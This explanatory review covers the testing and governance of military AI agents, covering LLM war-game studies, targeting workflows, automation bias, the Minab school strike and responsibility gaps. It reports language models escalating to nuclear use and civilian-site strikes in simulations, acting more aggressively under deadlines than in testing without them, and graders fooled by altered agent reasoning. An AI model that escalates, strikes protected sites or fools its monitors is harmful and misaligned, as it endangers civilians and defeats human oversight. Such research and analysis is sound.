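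Another difficulty with the assumption about goals is that an agent's output may look the same whether it changes a priority because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent. Testers have no settled criterion for telling which has happened.

Richard and colleagues cite an experiment on composability in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models. Each model had complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it shows that certifying two models as safe separately does not establish that they are safe together. The review leaves supervisability largely unassessed because that requires research into operators as well as machines.

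Classified programmes may have better methods than the public documents describe, and the researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts. The review is therefore good evidence about the published rules but weaker evidence about what the best military testers do.

### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this planning agent is safe to use in a headquarters". They think testers could support several narrower claims once the methods mature.

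Tests can support the claim that an agent is reliable in a particular role under stated conditions. Developers of driverless cars already list the roads, speeds and weather they have designed a car for. Such a list is harder to write for war, because the enemy will try to force the agent into conditions that aren't on it.

Testers can check the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer. An agent might produce a sound supply plan after searching a database it had no permission to use. Reading thousands of records of these steps is slow, so some testers have a second language model grade them. But Richard and colleagues cite a study in which altering an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the graders' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent.

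Hard limits are more dependable. Ordinary software can check each tool call before it runs and block, for instance, any message to another headquarters that an officer has not approved. This works only for rules that a programmer can state exactly, which excludes instructions such as "respect the commander's intent".

Finally, testers can measure how much an agent's results vary when it repeats a task with the same model, tools and starting memory. They need this measurement to tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation. The army can then keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, give it samples of live inputs, and compare its answers with those of the agent in service. Richard and colleagues want any remaining uncertainty to have an expiry condition and a named owner. For example, an approval might lapse after 90 days unless the named officer renews it.

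These proposals are sensible, but they remove much of what makes agents attractive. If an army approves an agent for one role, under listed conditions and with certain actions blocked, the agent is close to being a narrow system again. The approval is very weak evidence of what the agent would do if a commander used it for something else in an emergency.

### Language models in simulated wars

In war games, researchers give a language model a country, a crisis and a list of possible actions, and record its choices. There is usually no correct answer, so the games measure the model's tendencies rather than its accuracy.

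*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for much of the later work. In each simulation, one model played eight fictional countries, which responded to one another over 14 simulated days by choosing from 27 actions. The researchers scored each action from −2 for moves such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models they tested, now long out of date, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, as Stanford HAI points out in its summary.

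*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the design to study targeting. Six unnamed countries fought an air war over 14 turns, and each could choose three of 30 actions per turn. Ten of the actions were strikes on civilian sites, such as hospitals, or "dual-use" sites that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as railway stations. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, divided equally among simulations set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

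| Model | Simulations with any strike on a civilian site | Average civilian-site strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Deliberately attacking a civilian site breaks a basic rule of the law of war, so the number in the third column should be zero. Attacks on dual-use sites may be lawful, depending on the expected military gain and civilian harm. The strikes also became more harmful as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each type of target an expected number of civilian deaths based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average for strikes on civilian and dual-use sites rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

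Six countries each take three actions in each of 14 turns, which makes 252 choices per simulation. A player choosing at random from Drinkall's list would hit about 42 civilian sites per simulation, so even Llama 3.1 avoided them most of the time. But it did not avoid them reliably, and an army could not accept an officer who ordered three or four such attacks in a campaign.

### How a crisis could get out of hand

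The worst outcome researchers have in mind is a nuclear war nobody planned. It could begin when an AI system does something its users did not foresee, such as recommending that missile launchers leave their bases as a precaution. The other side's system detects the launchers and recommends a countermove, which the first system treats as a new threat. If both sides act on such advice faster than people can examine it, they may be close to war before anyone understands how the crisis began. If they have nuclear weapons, each may also fear losing them to a surprise attack.

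The faster two sides respond to each other, the more rounds can take place before someone intervenes. Suppose each side answers every move with one that is 10 per cent stronger. After 20 replies, the latest move is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as strong as the first. Leaders have almost three weeks to intervene before that point if each reply takes a day, but only 20 minutes if each takes a minute.

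*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even if all seven keep that promise, AI systems could shape the warnings and options that leaders see, or speed up a conventional conflict until leaders feel they have no good choices left.

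States may also be tempted to give up control on purpose. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither received the other's choice until both had committed. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

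Payne also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating by one to three rungs, and only the side that took it knew the escalation was unintended.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use on or near the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack. The table gives the share of each model's appearances in which it reached a given level.

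| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading for GPT-5.2. It reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level and the accident rule raised its choice to that level. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on a discussion forum, objects that the game then ended at once, so the model could not respond to the accident. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

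Nuclear threats rarely made the opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The most useful result for testers is that GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Opponents that had learned to predict restraint were wrong. In the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude was close to victory and predicted a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat and won. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have called GPT-5.2 cautious. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with different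 scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change.

### The same models give different answers

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI, used a much larger and simpler test. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

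In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common. Together, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up between 8 per cent of answers, for ERNIE, and 23 per cent, for GLM, both Chinese models.

Part of the apparent contradiction with Payne comes from what each study counts. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include at least one nuclear attack. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the setting. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, rarely used nuclear weapons when it answered single questions but did so in every game with a deadline.

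Jensen and colleagues also found that models often gave different answers to the same question. All five of a model's answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A staff officer who asked once would not know whether the advice was typical. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and chose nuclear use most often.

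Models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes took those doctrines into account.

### How far to trust the games

The rules of Payne's study reward escalation, which is a serious objection to it. Territory moves to whichever side chooses the higher rung, in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a side wins when its lead reaches five points. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so a refusal to make concessions may show that they understood the game rather than that they would give the same advice in a real crisis. But the rules did not force them to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side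 went beyond nuclear signalling.

Payne's briefings may also have influenced the models' behavior. They described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of high risk, and drew on the Cold War around 1960. Payne replies that the models played both sides and kept their distinct styles. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how any of them would behave with a different briefing or scoring system.

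Drinkall's game has a similar weakness, because half of its 30 actions were military strikes. Drinkall accepts that this may have encouraged aggression and that the study needed more tests with different prompts. Rivera and colleagues ran such tests in an earlier study, published in 2024. Removing the countries' goals significantly reduced severe actions by GPT-3.5, but none of the prompt changes had a statistically significant effect on GPT-4.

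To check their list of options, Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. The alternatives they proposed usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, as in diplomacy backed by pressure. Real advisers routinely do this, but most war games for language models give the models little chance to.

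Nobody dies or loses an election because of a decision in these games. There are also no human staff to question a model's advice, call an ally or ask for more time. Most of the studies have no human players for comparison, so nobody knows how often officers would have used nuclear weapons under Payne's rules. One exception is a US–China war game by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, language models in that game could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

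The games also leave out speed. They proceed in turns, and Payne sets deadlines in turns, not minutes. The games show that models can escalate against each other, but not whether real systems would escalate too fast for people to stop them.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature because users can easily reduce escalation. They repeated a version of the 2024 game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and made two kinds of change.

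They first lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model gives each possible next word a score s and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. Lowering the temperature makes unusual choices rarer. If only two words are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 88 per cent at T = 0.5. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48 per cent.

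They also added fewer than 50 words asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted. This reduced the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent.

These results are good evidence that language models are not bound to escalate. They are less reassuring about control. If 50 words can more than halve the score, a careless or hostile user could presumably raise it just as easily. Jensen and colleagues found that adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic strike made three of the eight models they tested significantly more likely to choose nuclear options, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

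Elbaum and Panter tested one small model and ran ten simulations for each change. Ten simulations without a nuclear attack are compatible with a true attack rate of up to 26 per cent. An army that wanted to rely on such a prompt would have to specify the model, the prompt, the temperature and the kinds of crisis, and include crises with deadlines. It would then need about 300 simulations without a nuclear attack to lower that upper limit to 1 per cent, and would have to start again when it installed a new model.

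## How human control of targeting works and where it weakens

When tests cannot show how an AI system will behave once deployed, armies usually promise that a person will check its output before anyone fires. How well this check works depends on which decisions that person can still make when a case reaches them, and on what they know about the case.

### One target, step by step

Suppose a US headquarters is hunting for a lorry that carries a rocket launcher. Its staff use the Maven Smart System, the display for planning and targeting that grew out of Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how such a system takes its users from detection to strike. The kill chain for this lorry might look like this:

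| Step | What the software can do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Searches drone video and satellite images and draws a yellow box around a possible launcher | Watches the boxes appear |
| Identify | Suggests a label | Approves or rejects the label |
| Track | Follows the lorry from one sensor to the next | Watches |
| Select | Gathers reports about the lorry and suggests it as a target | Chooses whether to make it a target |
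| Match a weapon | Ranks aircraft and missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel | Chooses from the ranking |
| Attack | Passes on the order | Approves the strike by giving the order |
| Assess | Shows new images of the site | Watches, and judges what the strike hit |

A person takes part in every row, but what happens in the early rows limits the choices left in the later ones. If cameras record 10,000 vehicles in a day and the software puts boxes around 200, an analyst can reject any of the 200 but will probably never look at the other 9,800. The officer who chooses a weapon likewise starts from a ranking that somebody else designed.

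Buildings usually go through a slower process. Staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, keep a list of fixed targets that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers also check each target in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. The slower process allows more time for checking, but also more time for the information to go out of date.

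### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop if the system cannot attack until a person approves, as when a drone crew must press a button to release each missile. A human is on the loop if the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Sailors are on the loop when they supervise a Phalanx, a ship's gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. If nobody can intervene once the system is active, the human is out of the loop.

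These terms describe a person's relation to one action, so different terms can apply to different steps of the same strike. In the hunt for the lorry, people are in the loop for the attack, on the loop for the tracking, and largely out of the loop when the software screens out 9,800 vehicles. An official who says that a human is always in the loop is usually referring only to the attack.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, describes how the person's role changes as AI systems become more autonomous. At first, people make the decisions. Later, they supervise choices that the software has already narrowed, and eventually they influence outcomes mainly beforehand, when they design the system and authorise its use. Annett and Giordano add that officers who judge a strike's results through the same data system that recommended it may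 mistake the system's consistency for success on the ground.

Supervision also takes time. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. A sailor might have time to check one such target, but with six at once, the sailor has about eight seconds for each. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that supervision under such pressure turns into rubber-stamping. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exemptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but it is far too short to find out who is inside a building.

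### Tracking and tracing

Someone who clicks "approve" on every target the system marks is in the loop but controls very little. Campaigners and diplomats therefore began to call for meaningful human control, which means that people understand and influence the use of force enough to be answerable for it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined this more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions.

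The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If the arrival of an ambulance is a reason not to fire, it has to change what the system does.

The tracing condition requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

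A weapon that acts without human approval at the moment of attack could meet both conditions. Requiring approval may not be enough to meet either one if the person giving it doesn't understand what they are looking at.

A homing munition that attacks any transmitting radar does well on tracing, because its function is simple enough for the officer who launches it to understand what it will do. Its tracking is crude, because it responds only to a radar signal and would attack an air-traffic radar at a civilian airport as readily as an enemy radar. The officer has to compensate by choosing a place and a time in which only enemy radars are likely to transmit. That is easier if the munition searches a small area for 20 minutes than if it searches a province for six hours.

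An agent built on a language model could track reasons much better. Suppose an officer tells it to list enemy launchers but leave out any that are close to children. If a patrol reports that families are sheltering in a barn, the agent can connect that message with a launcher parked beside it, which the munition could never do. But the agent might also interpret the instruction as "leave out launchers near buildings marked as schools" and ignore the barn. Testers can check for this by running the same case with and without the patrol's message and seeing whether the list changes, though each test covers only one kind of reason.

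Tracing is harder with the agent. The model's developer knows something about the model but nothing about this valley, the officer who knows the valley does not know how the agent will read an unusual order, and the contractor who wrote the agent's instructions may not know that the agent has since edited them. Their combined knowledge might satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition if one person had all of it, but the condition is not met when that knowledge is divided among three people.

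### How people use a machine's advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can make a review ineffective even when the reviewer has time. The largest experiment on it in a military setting, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

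Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. How much participants relied on AI also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

This suggests that a short introductory course could make an operator too trusting. But the researchers measured people's knowledge rather than assigning it at random, so the result doesn't show that training would change a person's trust in this way. The participants were also members of the public who faced no consequences for shooting down the wrong plane.

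Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested decisions about killing more directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then identified one from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot gave a second opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their choice in roughly two-thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. These participants were not soldiers either, and they had little except memory to rely on, which probably made them easier to sway.

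The effect on a campaign depends on how many errors reach the reviewers and how many they catch:

errors that get through = N × e × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of proposed targets, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch. If 2 per cent of 1,000 targets are wrong, reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the errors let two through. If haste or trust lowers the catch rate to 30 per cent, 14 get through. More time does not always raise c, because a reviewer who studies the same outdated photograph as the original analyst will probably repeat the analyst's mistake.

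During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a Patriot crew's computer classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the crew's training had not prepared them to spot false alarms. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, and the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working.

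On April 2 another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a false missile track and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so the order let it fire at once. The officer had meant only to prepare to fire and did not know that the order was the decisive step.

A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach made more sense for the heavy missile attack Patriot was designed to meet than for Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If every sortie had passed a Patriot and the system had mistaken one in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised about 41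 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in five would have been real.

Patriot was a narrow system. ARI classes it with older systems that run on fixed if-then rules and whose failures engineers can explain afterwards. The crews' deference therefore had little to do with modern AI. Investigators could at least find the faulty criteria and recommend changes, whereas a trained network may have no such rule to correct.

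People can also err by disregarding a machine that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the plane climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. A rule requiring operators to distrust their equipment would not have helped.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven existed. By the end of the first month the total was 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

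A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. This is the pace of the attacks, and it is easy to mistake for the time that someone spent checking each target. If reviewers work in parallel around the clock, the time they have is

average time per target = number of review teams × 86 seconds

Twenty teams would have almost half an hour for each target, and a hundred would have nearly two and a half hours. Staff could also have examined many of the targets long before the war. The US government has not published how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time available for review was "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

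Maven also reduced the number of people needed to produce targets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. CSIS rightly takes this as evidence of productivity, but it also means that far fewer people handle each target, so fewer have a chance to notice a mistake.

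According to Pentagon figures from 2024, repeated by Air Force Times, the Maven software identified objects less accurately than the analysts it helped. Its accuracy was about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS reports that Maven has improved greatly since then.

Fast targeting did not end the war. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. A commander cannot tell from a ranked list of targets whether another strike would help.

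### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reconstructs the attack from satellite images, video and interviews. The school was inside the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's elite military force. It had been part of the base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than ten years earlier. When staff heard that Tehran was being bombed, they phoned parents to collect their children, but many children were still waiting when the explosions came.

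Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. It puts the death toll between 157 and 168.

In March The Washington Post (2026) reported that the initial US investigation pointed to a US strike, probably caused by an intelligence error. According to Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed that information to Central Command. Officials told the Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the Pentagon then opened a formal investigation.

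Albergotti's sources, who were former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blamed human error. In their account, the compound had probably been on the target list for years. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because even an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for software told to search, but it applies to Maven only if someone had set it up to do so.

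An official told the Associated Press that a US government analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but the people who prepared the target did not know. The analyst recorded the changes in 2019 in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, according to a September Bloomberg report relayed in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) ("Pentagon investigators: a series of US errors led to the attack on an Iranian school"). Commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

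The same report says Maven played a part in the failure. Officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence on possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, the staff were relying on a check that nobody had agreed to provide. They had overestimated what the system did, an easy mistake to make with software that does so many other things.

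Several headlines went further than this. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) names only AI in its headline, but its summary lists reliance on AI alongside old intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* ("Pentagon investigators say Palantir's AI was the cause") also presents a contributing factor as the cause.

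Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's staff cuts at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence removed a check that did not depend on Maven. A former branch chief there told the Associated Press that staff already knew the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites were out of date, but that the cuts stopped their work on updating them.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians. The comparison is a good reason not to treat the failure as new, but such errors can become more frequent if commanders strike more targets from the same flawed records. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed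 up such errors, and that the biggest risk is nobody checking the results afterwards.

Accounts still differ on whether Maven proposed the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site, while Albergotti's sources describe a target from an old list. Both accounts could be true, because Maven could have recommended a site that people had put on the list years before. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

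The Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26. President Trump said in June that he had not read the report and did not think the United States was responsible. After the 2021 strike in Afghanistan, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

### What the language model did

Even less is public about a general-purpose model's role. Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language-model features, according to CSIS. Albergotti reports that Claude scanned and summarised documents, and that language models were a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

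These claims may describe the same software in different words. If a model summarises the files on 3,000 sites and an officer attacks the 1,000 with the most convincing summaries, one person could say the model summarised documents and another that it suggested targets. Other features of Maven can recommend targets without a language model.

Claude may not have been the only such model in the campaign. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the Trump administration said in a court case over one of Elon Musk's data centres that it had used Grok, his company's AI model, for strikes on Iran. That does not show that Grok was used in the decision about Minab.

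Nobody has shown publicly that any language model processed the file on the Minab compound. The system's logs might record whether one did, what documents it received and whether an officer read its summary. A model could have used the analyst's 2019 note only if it had access to the system that held the note. With access, it might have found the note in seconds, or left it out of an otherwise accurate summary.

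### Whether a final human decision is enough

Officials often answer worries about AI targeting by pointing to the person who gives the last order. In September 2026 witnesses told Congress that this approval may not ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Davidovic makes the most detailed case for that view, about language-model agents that merge sensor data and analyse intelligence. The argument has five steps:

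1. Almost every proposal for governing military AI requires human judgement in some form. The draft text in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, for instance, asks for "context-appropriate human judgment and control".
2. Whatever else this means, a person's judgement must be an important part of the explanation and justification for what happened.
3. The analysis of data largely determines why a force attacks one target and not another.
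4. An agent that does this analysis takes over the initiative and interpretation that used to belong to people.
5. Human judgement then no longer explains the outcome in the right way, so the requirement is not met.

Davidovic considers the objection that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design, test and authorise the agent. Davidovic accepts that a person need not act at every step, but argues that human intentions stop explaining the result when the human decisions are too far removed from it. An agent that sets its own smaller goals and draws on its own memories may do something that neither its developer nor its commander had in mind. This argument is convincing for an agent with an open-ended job, but much less so for a munition whose makers tested it for a single task. Davidovic does not say where that point lies, and calls this one of the most important questions in the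 debate.

Another objection is that people could monitor the agent as it works. Davidovic takes this seriously but thinks no person could follow so many decisions in real time. A second AI system would have to do the monitoring, and it would also interpret events. The person supervising that system would judge whether it was working properly, not whether a lorry was carrying rockets.

A person may still decide whether to fire, but Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect owned the right kind of gun and that someone similar was near the scene, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. Although the prosecutor signed the charge, the officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake.

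The comparison fits Minab well, but the omission there seems to have come from people and disconnected databases. Commanders have always depended on staff who decide what to leave out. If filtered information made a commander's judgement worthless, human control would have failed long before AI. Davidovic could reply that when a human analyst filters the reports, a human judgement still explains the result, and investigators can question the analyst. That is a good answer about responsibility, but it does not show that an agent would make more mistakes. An agent with access to the 2019 note might have prevented the strike.

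Davidovic lists safety, assigning responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions as reasons people want human judgement. An AI agent could improve safety while making responsibility harder to assign, so a conclusion about one of these does not necessarily hold for the others.

An army could also recover some judgement over the filtering. Suppose an agent discards 9,800 reports, and analysts reread 300 of them at random without finding a mistake. By the rule for clean records, the agent probably discarded no more than about 1 per cent wrongly, which could still mean 98 reports. Rereading a sample lets analysts check the agent's selection as well as its conclusions, but it takes time that commanders may not have.

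Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents would be unrealistic and proposes relying less on human approval as a safeguard. Under this proposal, armies should test people and agents together, build limits into parts of the software that no language model interprets, and decide how far human judgement may be from the outcome. Human control can still reduce risk in simpler systems, such as a one-way attack drone that recognises objects. This advice is dangerous because an army might dismiss human approval as a formality and drop it before the other safeguards exist.

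### Commanders and handlers

Some researchers want to change the person's role instead. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "control" suits machines with little autonomy and encourages people to micromanage more autonomous ones. They want to build on mission command, an approach with Prussian roots that many Western armies say they follow. A commander sets out the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it.

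A commander might order an agent to find the launchers in a valley by dawn, risk no more than two drones, and keep away from the town. The commander would not approve each flight. This is how people would use a capable agent, and it keeps the commander responsible for the purpose and the limits.

Mission command depends on trust, and the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues draw on ties trust to competence in the assigned task. A captain is also expected to notice when a new situation defeats the purpose of an order, and to respond accordingly. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

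If nobody knows the range of an agent's abilities, a commander cannot tell which tasks it can handle. Hard limits can keep drones away from the town, but they do not help with dangers nobody thought to mention, and those are the cases where mission command relies most on the subordinate's understanding. The proposal therefore works only for tasks on which an army has tested the agent. For other tasks, the commander would have to trust the agent without grounds.

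Wood's handler proposal puts more weight on experience with a particular system. A user can blame a faulty tool, but a handler is expected to know the animal, judge when it is fit to work and answer for bringing it. Wood believes this makes responsibility easier to trace.

Wood also distinguishes two kinds of trust, following research by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. People may trust something's performance, believing it capable and reliable, or its morals, believing it sincere and ethical. A targeting system could find and hit enemy vehicles every time without ever taking account of civilians nearby. A system that holds back more often would look less reliable if judged by its number of strikes, but might deserve more trust. A handler who had only seen the first system succeed on an empty range would not know whether it would hold back near civilians.

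An analyst who has worked with a fixed image classifier for a year may know that it confuses lorries with launchers at dusk, and can check those labels more carefully. With a general-purpose model, a year of using it to summarise reports may teach the analyst very little about how it plans a strike. Operators would have to requalify for each kind of work whenever the model changed, and commanders would have to accept their refusal to use it for work they hadn't qualified for.

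## Who is responsible when an opaque system causes unlawful harm

After an unlawful strike, investigators can usually name the people who built, tested, bought and used the equipment. If the equipment is opaque and acts by itself, they may find that none of these people controlled what it did or could have foreseen it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, though they disagree about whether such gaps exist. Under criminal law, everyone may go unpunished even when several people were at fault.

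### Learning machines and the operating manual

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which begins with ordinary machines. An operating manual describes how a machine will behave in normal use, which passes control from the maker to the user. People know how candles behave, so someone who burns down their house with one is responsible for the fire. But if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

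Matthias argues that machines which learn no longer fit this arrangement:

1. A person is fairly responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Neither the maker nor the user can fully predict or control what some learning machines do.
3. Therefore nobody can fairly be responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its maker must permit them.

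Opacity mainly affects the knowledge condition for responsibility, because nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by inspecting it. Learning during use and acting without supervision both weaken control. Matthias's examples are single-purpose systems, such as a lift that can strand an executive but cannot start choosing targets. A general-purpose model makes the problem worse, because no manual could list everything it might do.

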